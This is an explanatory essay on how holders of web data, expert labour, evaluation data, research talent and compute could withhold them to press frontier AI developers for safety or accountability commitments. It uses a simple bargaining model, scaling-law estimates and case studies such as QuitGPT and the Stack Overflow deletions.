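# Withholding data, labour and supplies as leverage over frontier AI developers

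## What AI developers need from others, and when refusing it gives bargaining power

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They depend on inputs that other people control: text to train on, specialists to correct the model, researchers, chips, data centres, electricity and land. Whoever controls an input can refuse to supply it or set conditions for supplying it. Some academics and campaigners want to use that power to change how developers behave, much as a union uses a strike.

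Those who withhold an input might ask the developer for a safety commitment, which is a promise about how it will build, test, release or restrict its systems. Or they might ask for an accountability commitment, which is a promise to let outsiders inspect its conduct or enforce its promises. They have leverage if refusing their demand would leave the developer worse off than meeting it. That depends a good deal on who holds the input and what the developer could use instead.

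### The inputs and who controls them

A language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web. Millions of site owners control that text, and hardly any of them owns enough to matter alone. They usually refuse through robots.txt, a small file listing the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) that should stay out. Few owners use it against AI. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. Popular sites refuse more often. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites disallow OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, against 13.4% of the top 100,000. Press Gazette reports that 81% of leading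 American news sites and 77% of leading British ones block training bots.

Control of web text is more concentrated than the number of owners suggests, because many owners don't write their own opt-out file. Lawenda traced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak list to defaults set by platforms or hosting companies. A setting that is on by default reaches 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites, while one that owners must switch on reaches 2.1% at most. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has this kind of power on a bigger scale. In July 2026 it announced that it would, by default, block AI training bots from pages with advertising, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*.

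Site owners have weaknesses too, though. Robots.txt is only a request, and *terms.txt* (2026) points out that it cannot verify that a program calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot. Many owners also need the search traffic that some of the same companies send them. Cloudflare dropped a plan to block Googlebot, Google's search crawler, on sites that refuse AI training. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, gives figures that explain the decision, whether or not Cloudflare saw it that way: 17% of its sites block AI training, but under 1% opt out of search.

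After pre-training, developers train the model further on the work of specialists, who write good answers and grade the model's answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a condensed matter physicist. There are many specialists, but developers hire many of them through a few intermediaries, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor alone has more than five million experts in its network.

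Even an intermediary of that size may have little bargaining power, because it depends on the developers it would be refusing. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. If Mercor refused to serve them, it would lose nearly all its income. Developers can also switch suppliers. When Meta made a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI and Google reportedly took their business to Surge (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Developers could also do the work in-house, or replace some human feedback with simulated software in which a model practises tasks, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Mercor's finances.

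Evaluation data, the questions used to test what a finished model can do, comes from a much smaller group. Developers sometimes buy it. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the test's 300 core problems and can see all but a holdout set. Mathematicians keep more control in the First Proof project. For its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), they submitted research problems with unpublished solutions, and the organisers chose ten. First Proof (2026) reported in October that thirty experts graded the AI systems' answers and that Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund the round with unrestricted donations. The project publishes the problems and solutions afterwards, so it needs new problems from mathematicians for each round.

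That recurring need gives the mathematicians some leverage, but using it is awkward for anyone whose aim is safety, because fewer good tests would also mean that outsiders know less about what the models can do. Running tests without handing them over to the developer might partly solve this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for proprietary benchmarks.

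Research labour is the one input that no company can own. Employees can resign, and outside academics can decline to collaborate, advise or take funding. Each researcher therefore controls their own labour, but a few matter far more to a developer than the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in late 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay packages. Such offers suggest that a developer would lose a lot if these researchers stayed away, but also that it would try to fill a vacancy by outbidding another employer.

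Control is most concentrated in chips and the cloud capacity built from them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most leading AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports that OpenAI gets its capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon.

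Google DeepMind's parent is the largest owner of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* puts Google's share at around 25% of the world total, about three quarters of it on chips Google designed. No outside cloud company or chip designer could therefore have the leverage over DeepMind that Microsoft could have over OpenAI.

Chip and cloud sellers need their customers too. Four or five buyers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a developer that lost one cloud supplier could bid for some of the rest if it had the money. This would be expensive, since the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Even rivals sometimes supply each other.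 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from xAI in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

Data centres need power and land, and the amounts they need have grown very fast. The sites OpenAI rents had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI. Utilities, grid operators, landowners and local governments control these inputs. Each can be decisive in its own area, where there is often only one grid to connect to. But a developer or its cloud supplier can usually look elsewhere, so a single refusal is more likely to delay capacity than to prevent it.

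### Five ways to refuse

A data strike is a coordinated refusal to supply data, or the withdrawal of data already supplied. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists it among several ways the public can exploit technology companies' dependence on its data. A collective licence is a single licence covering the works of many rightsholders, sold by a body that acts for them. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes joint ventures that would pool data, negotiate licence terms and block training that bypasses them. In a researcher boycott, researchers outside the companies refuse to collaborate with them, advise them, take their money or let them use the researchers' names. A talent refusal is a refusal to join a developer, to stay there, or to work on a particular project. A supplier condition is a requirement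 about the developer's conduct that a seller of chips, cloud capacity, power, land, finance or insurance includes in its terms of supply.

In a consumer boycott, customers withhold money rather than data, labour or supplies. A developer that loses subscribers still has its model and can look for other customers or investors, whereas losing an input may mean it has to build a worse model or build it later.

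Unlike both, law compels companies, and a regulator need not offer them any incentive beyond the threat of a penalty. Law can also reinforce a refusal. The European Union permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightsholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form, and its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect the reservation, as Lawenda explains. In Europe, developers can therefore have a legal duty to respect a refusal written in robots.txt, even though the file itself cannot block their crawlers.

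The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Hirschman observed that managers listen more to people who could leave, but that where leaving is easy, fewer people complain, and the first to leave are often those who would have complained most effectively. He treated the boycott as a hybrid, in which people leave but promise to come back if the organisation changes.

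That promise matters for all five methods, because refusers cannot bargain without saying what would bring them back. An engineer who quietly resigns over safety makes no such promise, so the company loses an employee and a critic but has no offer to accept.

### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a developer's business is worth V with a particular input and S with the best substitute. A group refuses to supply the input unless the developer makes a commitment that would cost it c. Let p be the chance that the group stays together long enough to force the developer to use the substitute.

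If the developer gives in, it keeps the input and pays for the commitment, which leaves it with V − c. If it turns the group down, it ends up with S with probability p and with V otherwise, so on average it has V − p × (V − S). Giving in is the better choice when

c < p × (V − S).

Take V = 100, S = 85 and p = 0.6. Losing the input would cost the developer 15, but there is only a 60% chance of that, so the expected loss is 9. It accepts any commitment that costs it less than 9 and rejects anything dearer. Other values of S and p give other ceilings:

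| Value with the substitute (S) | Chance that the refusal holds (p) | The commitment must cost less than |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 95 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 85 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 36 |

Either a better substitute (second row) or a weaker coalition (third row) cuts the ceiling to a third of what it was. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one cannot make up for having almost none of the other. A perfectly united group gets very little if what it holds is easy to replace, and so does a group that holds something irreplaceable but is sure to fall apart.

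Web text does badly on both counts. Losing one site hardly affects a developer, and a strike large enough to matter needs thousands of owners to hold out together. Synthetic data (training data produced by AI models or other programs) may raise S further. Advanced chips are closer to the last row. A chip designer also has no coalition to keep together, but p is still below 1 because the firm must be willing to turn away one of its largest customers.

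This formula is a simplification, and some of what it omits would change the numbers considerably. A cautious company might pay more than 9 to remove a 60% chance of losing 15, while a company that expects one concession to invite the next demand would pay less. The formula also omits changes over time. S tends to rise as the developer finds workarounds, while p may fall as the refusers run short of money or patience. Competition matters too. If a refusal hits only one developer, its customers can move to a rival that still has the input, which makes S lower than it would be if every developer faced the same refusal. The formula reflects the refusers' own losses only in so far as they lower p.

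### Asking for money and asking for commitments

The ceiling applies to any demand, whether for money or for a change in conduct. Cloudflare's July plan was mainly a demand for money. According to Constantin, Cloudflare wanted AI companies to pay, and publishers to receive a share when their content shapes an AI answer. If the same publishers instead kept their pages closed until a developer agreed to let independent testers examine each new model before release and publish their findings, they would be demanding an accountability commitment.

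If the payment and the testing each cost the developer 8, they are the same demand in the model. But they are very different for the publishers, who keep the payment and share the benefits of testing with everybody, including publishers who never refused anything (the free-rider problem). Money is also easy to divide, so a developer can offer private deals to the few publishers whose text it most wants, and each one that accepts lowers p for the rest. Publishers can also easily check whether a payment has arrived, whereas a promise about testing has to be kept for years by a company that already has the data.

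Commitments do have one advantage over payments, because the ceiling limits what a demand may cost the developer but not how much good it does. Access for outside testers might cost a developer 2 and be worth far more than that to the public, while a payment of 2 is worth 2 to whoever receives it. People with weak leverage may therefore do better to seek commitments that cost the developer little and have large benefits than to ask for the most expensive thing they can get.

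Refusals have won limits on companies' conduct before, though not from AI developers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike ended in an agreement that bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. Those terms protect the people who went on strike, who can tell from their own credit and pay whether a studio has kept to them. A developer's promise to test a model before release mostly protects people who took no part in the bargaining and who have no comparable way to tell whether the developer is keeping it.

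## The case for data strikes

Most of the theory behind data strikes comes from the computer scientists Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht and their colleagues, who began publishing on it in 2019. They started with recommender systems and search engines, which improve as people click, rate and post. Technology companies rely on this unpaid work, so users can hurt them by withholding it, which is leverage that a supermarket's customers don't have.

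Vincent and colleagues describe three ways to use this power. People can withhold data by leaving a service, using privacy tools or deleting what they have already supplied. They can redirect it to a competitor whose conduct they prefer, which the researchers call conscious data contribution. Or they can alter it so that the company's models learn from misleading material.

Altering data is the hardest of these tactics to defend. It depends on deception, may break computer-misuse laws, and can harm people who rely on the system, for example in medical decisions. A company that detects the altered data can delete it, which leaves the protest with no more effect than withholding the data. Alteration is also an odd way to press a developer to be more careful, since it would make the model less reliable.

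Deletion has a weakness of its own, because a model keeps what it learned from data that the company later erases. Deleting data therefore affects only future models, unless a regulator orders the company to delete existing ones too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

### Simulated strikes on recommender systems

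Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated data strikes and boycotts using MovieLens, a public dataset with a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They removed the ratings of a random group of users, retrained a recommender on the rest, and measured the share of films people liked that still ranked near the top of their recommendations. They did this for 16 group sizes, from 0.01% to 99% of users, with 250 random draws for each. Strikers kept using the service but got the same generic recommendations as a new user, while boycotters left altogether.

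With everybody's data, the system found 77.4% of the films people liked. A strike by 30% of users lowered this to 76.7%, and a boycott by 30% lowered it to 53.9%. Nearly all of the boycott's effect came from lost customers rather than lost data, since losing 30% of users would by itself lower the figure to about 54%.

The researchers argue that even a drop of 0.7 points matters. Ranking films by their average rating, with no personalisation, scored only 1.4 points below the full system, so the strike removed about half of what personalisation added. They cite evidence that a margin of this sort was worth $1 billion to Netflix. A strike by 37.5% of users lowered accuracy to that of an algorithm from 1999.

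Strikes did less damage when the researchers repeated the experiment on a larger dataset, with 20 million ratings. A strike by 30% of users removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation, compared with 50% in the smaller dataset, and most of the harm fell on the strikers, who had given up their own personal recommendations. Non-strikers lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset. 77% of users would have had to strike to hurt them as much as in the smaller dataset.

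That difference matters a lot for language models. A chatbot can answer a stranger's question well, so strikers do little damage by withholding information about themselves. They have to make the chatbot worse for everyone else, and that effect nearly vanished in the larger dataset.

Strikes by people with similar tastes were more promising. When half of the horror fans withheld their ratings, recommendations for the other horror fans lost about seven times as much accuracy as those for the remaining users, although the loss was still only 0.24%. But when half of the artists went on strike, recommendations for the other artists got slightly better.

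The researchers considered 30% a realistic turnout because surveys had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some point boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. This seems very optimistic, because far more people have boycotted something at some point than would strike against one company at the same time. Quartz put 30% of Netflix's users at about 55 million subscribers.

Redirecting data to a competitor takes fewer people than a data strike. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, simulated a large company and a small rival on four tasks: recommending films, recommending Pinterest images, classifying pictures and spotting abusive comments. If 20% of users gave their data to the rival, it closed at least 80% of the gap between a crude baseline and the large company's best performance. Adding a strike by 30%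 of users against the large company closed at most another 5% of that gap.

Diminishing returns explain both results. A system improves a lot with the first data it receives and only a little with later data, so giving data to a company that has hardly any does far more than withholding it from a company that has plenty. But a rival to a frontier developer would also need chips and money. Vincent and colleagues add that giving data to a rival doesn't help if the technology is harmful whoever runs it. For example, someone who fears that AI companies are racing each other recklessly gains nothing by helping one of them go faster.

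### What a strike would do to a language model

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how website owners' refusals to be crawled affect a language model. They took FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text, and removed every document from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) by 8%. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Each had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns) and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

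The refusals made no difference to general knowledge. The model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% on ten standard tests, and the model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8%. The researchers then simulated a much larger strike by also removing 1,158 news publishers, which cut the tokens by about another 4% and left the average at 42.6%.

The model trained without the blocked sites was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. The clearest loss of specialised knowledge was in medicine. In a separate experiment, the researchers took a model that had never seen the blocked sites and trained it further, with or without the blocked medical sites. Including them raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding blocked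 news sites, or blocked maths and science sites, had no consistent effect.

The loss of so many publishers matters so little partly because other sites copy their work, and publishers can't block those copies. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with the *New York Times*, and 0.267% still did after the researchers had removed the blocked sites. Blocking also doesn't remove pages already collected by Common Crawl, the archive from which FineWeb-Edu comes, because Common Crawl follows a site's wishes as they stand when it copies a page.

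The models in this study were tiny by frontier standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether bigger models would show a larger loss. They might, since they memorise more of the rare text they see.

A formula for much larger models also suggests that random losses do little harm. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained hundreds of models of different sizes and fitted an equation to the results. They then used their findings to build a model called Chinchilla, and the equation usually goes by that name:

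loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. A data strike reduces D, which increases the third term.

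The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937.

Suppose a strike removes 30% of the data at random. D falls to 0.98 trillion and the last term rises to 0.180. The loss becomes 1.954, so the model's predictions are less than 1% worse.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the equation with those constants fitted them badly. The original paper had rounded β too coarsely, and its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. Besiroglu and colleagues instead estimate E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the strike does even less damage.

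The equation also shows what it would cost the developer to repair the damage without getting the data back. It could train a larger model on the data it still has. Computing power for training grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so the cost is easy to work out:

| Constants | Loss with all data | Loss after 30% strike | Model size that restores the original loss | Extra computing power for training |
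|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.937 | 1.954 | 138 billion parameters | 38% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.974 | 1.984 | 104 billion parameters | 4% |

Under the better-fitting constants, a developer could offset the loss of 30% of its data to a strike with about 4% more computing power, although the larger model would also cost more to run. In the bargaining model, S would be almost as high as V. To raise the loss by 0.1, strikers would have to remove 82% of the data under the original constants and 90% under the re-estimated ones.

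The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the experiments behind the equation stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so even Chinchilla lies outside their range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that extending such equations beyond the data can be very unreliable. For four published sets of experiments, they found curves that fitted the data at least as well as the curve produced by the standard method. At 300 times the largest experiment's computing power, those curves gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. More reassuringly, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Chinchilla's main results survive sizable errors in the model sizes used to calculate them. Under both sets of constants,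 a random 30% strike has a small effect on a model of Chinchilla's size, but neither set is a safe guide to the exact effect on a frontier model today.

### Scarce data and easy switching

The Chinchilla equation treats all tokens as interchangeable. This is reasonable if the strikers are a random sample of the web, but wrong if they are the only people who write about a subject. If ten specialists withheld everything they had written on a rare disease, D would shrink by a negligible fraction and the average loss would barely change, but the model might have nowhere else to learn what they know. The medical results of Fan and colleagues offer some support for this, although the effects they found were small.

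Experts can also withhold evaluation data, which is separate from the training data. A developer that wants to sell a model to structural engineers, for example, needs engineers to write difficult problems and judge the answers. If they refuse, the model is no worse, but the developer loses its best way of finding out how good the model is and convincing buyers of its quality. The refusal also takes effect immediately, whereas withholding training data affects only later models.

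Vincent (2026) concedes in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* that frontier AI has made mass strikes harder, because each person's share of a training set shrinks as the set grows. Consistent with this, the Chinchilla equation with its original constants predicts that with ten times as many tokens, a 30% strike would add only 0.009 to the loss, about half as much as before. But Vincent argues that small groups have gained power. As developers push general-purpose models into more fields, they run into "niche bottlenecks", where a few experts control both the valuable data and the ability to judge the results, so each expert has far more influence than one of the millions of contributors to a web crawl.

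Vincent expects developers to reduce their dependence on the public by using licensed data, private collections and synthetic data. He thinks this moves leverage towards scarce data rather than destroying it.

This is probably the best version of the case for data strikes, because it improves both of the terms that matter in the bargaining model. Scarce data has poor substitutes, which lowers S, and ten people can coordinate more easily than ten million, which raises p. But the experts can threaten the developer only with the loss of what their own specialty is worth to it. If the whole business is worth 100 and rare-disease medicine accounts for 1, then even a perfectly united group of rare-disease specialists can't win a commitment that costs the developer more than 1. They could win a cheap one, such as publishing the results of medical tests. For anything expensive, experts in many fields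 would have to refuse together, which would bring back some of the difficulty of coordinating a large group.

Vincent also argues that users can now switch between AI products very easily. Most of what they would take with them is text, such as chat histories and settings files, and many tools work with any company's model. Developers may try to keep customers with features that remember their preferences, but he points out that a capable AI agent could help move those memories elsewhere. He advises people to turn off the setting that lets companies train on their chats, and to rotate between products so that they could leave one quickly.

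Easy switching helps people join a protest and stay in it, but it also makes it just as easy for them to go back before the company has conceded anything. Much of the pressure from switching comes from lost subscriptions rather than lost data, as it did for the simulated boycotts in 2019.

### What withdrawals have achieved

Publishers have made the largest withdrawal of data so far by blocking crawlers. Fan and colleagues traced the sites that contributed most of the blocked documents in their collection and found that some were refusing the crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as early as 2021. The sites began blocking OpenAI's crawler in mid-2023 and those of other large technology companies by mid-2024. By April 2024, blocks covered 5% to 7% of the tokens in three widely used collections of web text. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, analyses the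 trend in more detail.

Publishers mostly want control over their work and payment for it. The *New York Times*, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles without permission. Some publishers have since obtained licence deals, but they were not bargaining for safety. Safety measures would also be hard to demand by blocking crawlers, because a standard robots.txt file cannot state what a developer must do to regain access.

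Protests by users of online platforms have had a wider range of aims. In 2015 Reddit users disrupted the site in support of an employee they thought it had wrongly dismissed, and some moved to rivals such as Voat. In 2018 the organisers of a Facebook users' strike made demands much closer to accountability commitments. According to *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018), they wanted an independent investigation of all Facebook's data breaches since 2007 and monthly audits of its compliance with local laws. As its title suggests, the essay treats such strikes as not yet successful.

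In Reddit's next big protest, in June 2023, moderators closed thousands of communities to the public to press the company to drop or reduce new charges for access to its data. The charges threatened popular apps made by outside developers. Reddit had introduced the charges partly so that AI companies would have to pay for its users' posts. The protesters were therefore resisting a policy that restricted AI developers' access to data, although this was not their aim. Reddit kept the charges, with exceptions for some accessibility apps.

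The protest at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, was a data strike in the full sense. When the site announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some contributors deleted or overwrote their own answers because they objected to the company supplying their work to an AI developer without asking them. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. It could restore the answers because contributors grant the site an irrevocable licence, so they no longer controlled the data they were trying to withhold. Neither this protest nor the Reddit one in 2023 asked for a safety commitment.

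QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to stop using ChatGPT, is mainly a consumer boycott, but people who leave also stop supplying OpenAI with their conversations. Those who move to a competitor supply that company instead. The campaign did not originally make demands about safety. In February 2026, when it claimed 700,000 supporters, Futurism reported that it objected to a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of a ChatGPT-powered recruitment tool. QuitGPT promised to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Donald Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund.

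OpenAI then agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models on a classified network, after a dispute between the department and Anthropic. Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* on 2 March that QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million participants. The protesters' demands now included a safety commitment. They wanted OpenAI to make a public, legally binding commitment to take no part in developing tools for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'*.

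QuitGPT's count of 2.5 million included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media, as FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if all 2.5 million had left, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3% of them. A strike on the scale of the 2019 simulations would need 270 million. But NDTV's *Over 2.5 Million Users Boycott ChatGPT. Here's Why* reports that American uninstalls of the app rose 295% from one day to the next after the announcement. It is hard to tell how much of that rise was due to QuitGPT and how much to the news itself.

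In a later interview with Psst.org, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers claimed 4.5 million participants and estimated that they had directly caused more than 200,000 subscription cancellations, a figure that Psst.org had not verified. Asked what they had concretely achieved, they cited the cancellations, some resignations at OpenAI, and chief executive Sam Altman's admission to staff that he had handled the Pentagon deal badly. They mentioned no commitment from OpenAI, and said they would continue until it had met their demands and someone had verified this. The campaign was still running in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reported on it as OpenAI prepared to go public.

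QuitGPT asks people to give up one company's product, which is easy when several others are about as good. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called in September for a public boycott of the whole technology, arguing that the frontier developers have no serious plan for managing its risks. His reasons have more to do with safety than QuitGPT's original ones did, but people who join his boycott can't simply switch from ChatGPT to Claude.

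## The case for collective licensing

A data strike depends on thousands of owners each refusing access to their data and continuing to refuse. Under a collective licence, they authorise a single body to deal with developers on their behalf. Music has been licensed this way for more than a century. A radio station, for example, buys a licence from a society of songwriters instead of negotiating with each one. Supporters hope the same arrangement will get small rightsholders paid for AI uses of their work, and some also hope it will give the public a say in what developers build.

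### From mandate to payout

Rightsholders begin by giving a mandate to a collective management organisation. The News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) explains that, unlike an agent, the organisation takes over its members' rights and acts as the licensor. But many mandates are non-exclusive, so members can also sell their own licences.

The organisation then decides which works the licence covers, what the buyer may do with them, and the price. AI licences usually separate training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and uses them to write an answer. Britain's new generative AI licence, led by the non-profit Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), lets publishers choose both the works and the uses, according to *AI and Publishing*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. A developer that accepts the terms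 pays a fee for access to the works. The organisation deducts its costs and divides the rest according to how much buyers used each work, as far as is practical.

The licences described so far are voluntary and cover only the works of people who joined. An extended collective licence, which the Nordic countries introduced in the 1960s, at first for broadcasting, also covers the works of people who did not. Once an organisation represents a substantial share of the rightsholders in a field, the law extends its agreements to everyone else in that field, who can then claim payment and can usually opt out. Under a statutory levy, the legislature permits the use and makes companies pay for it, so rightsholders get money but generally can't refuse. This is a problem for anyone who wants leverage, because the forms that cover the most works leave rightsholders least able to withhold them.

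An invented example shows how the division works. An AI search product earns $200 million a year, and its owner pays a collective 5% of that, or $10 million. Administration takes $1 million. The collective's members are one large publisher and 1,000 small sites. Over the year the product draws on the large publisher's articles 40 million times and credits the publisher in 30 million of those cases. It draws on each small site 20,000 times and credits the site in half of them. The remaining $9 million could go out under several rules:

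| Rule for dividing $9 million | Large publisher | Each small site |
|---|---|---|
| Every use earns the same | $6,000,000 | $3,000 |
| Credited uses count double | $6,300,000 | $2,700 |
| Credited uses count double, but members share a fifth of the money equally | about $5,042,000 | about $3,960 |

$2,700 would not pay for a lawyer to negotiate a small site's own deal, so the site gains from the collective under any of these rules. But if the product's owner offers the large publisher $7 million to deal directly, the publisher does better by leaving, and the collective loses the source of two thirds of the uses.

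### Why bargain together

The fullest argument for joint bargaining is *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, by Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li. They start from an old problem in economics. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and its producers earn a return only if something limits the copying. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting insights from a large body of text have all limited it. AI removes much of that difficulty, so the gains go mostly to whoever has the capital to exploit public information at scale, while journalists, researchers and artists lose their reason to produce more of it. Small and medium-sized producers are too weak to change this alone, so Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose that these producers appoint representatives.

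The legal scholar Matthew Sag starts from a similar premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, that licensing for training cannot scale. One work adds almost nothing to a training corpus of a trillion tokens, so he thinks developers have too few rightsholders worth negotiating with.

Each work is worth almost nothing to a developer that has all the others, which is a good argument against individual licences. It is also the best argument for a collective licence, because a developer with none of the works would have no language model. A joint seller can price the whole collection rather than the addition of one more page. To do so, it has to control most of the collection, and no voluntary scheme covers anywhere near that much of the web. A collective of general web publishers would probably need a law that lets it license non-members' works too.

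A collective in a specialised field needs far fewer members. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* recommends that such groups build unique datasets, keep them out of public view and let a "trusted data intermediary" negotiate over access. Individuals would have a right to opt out of any intermediary. The foundation, where Prewitt works, has helped to design an intermediary for recordings by British choirs, with the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst and the Serpentine gallery's technology team. It is building another for news organisations with the OpenMined Foundation, including a tool for managing who may train on their private data. These are pilots, and a choir dataset is unlikely to matter much to a frontier developer, but they show how a group could set rules for its data before handing any over.

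A representative also makes a refusal more believable. Strikers must trust each other to hold out, whereas members who have handed their rights to a representative can't sell them to the developer themselves. In the bargaining model, this raises p, the chance that the refusal holds. Most of this benefit disappears if the mandate is non-exclusive, because a developer can then buy out the most valuable members. Vincent, Prewitt and Li worry that competition authorities might treat such bargaining as a cartel, and ask regulators to protect it.

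Vincent, Prewitt and Li say the representatives would ask for reporting duties and limits on what developers do with the resulting models, as well as pay. They also make two arguments about safety. The first is that a race to control all valuable information favours whichever company is most willing to set safety aside, so spreading bargaining power would reduce that advantage. The second is that auditors need data the model has never seen, and intermediaries could hold some back for testing. The second argument seems stronger to me in practice, because a body that already stores unpublished data could act on it without first changing the structure of the industry.

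### Why refusal depends on copyright law

If a developer can lawfully copy a work without permission, refusing to license it deprives the developer of nothing. In the bargaining model, S then equals V, and the developer will concede nothing. The owner may still be able to keep the work out of reach with a paywall, but that control over access doesn't depend on copyright.

A copyright holder's refusal has some force because the law is uncertain. A developer that sees a 10% chance of having to pay $3,000 for using a book without permission faces an expected cost of $300, so it should prefer any licence that costs less than that.

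In the United States, the question is whether training counts as fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but suggested that authors with better evidence of market harm could win. PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) mentions more than 55 AI lawsuits related to publishing and describes the law as unsettled.

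Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and the authors obtained no safety commitment. It is a weaker precedent for refusal than the sum suggests, because Anthropic was legally exposed by how it had acquired the books. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can avoid that problem by buying and scanning printed copies, as Anthropic also did, and authors cannot stop it from buying them.

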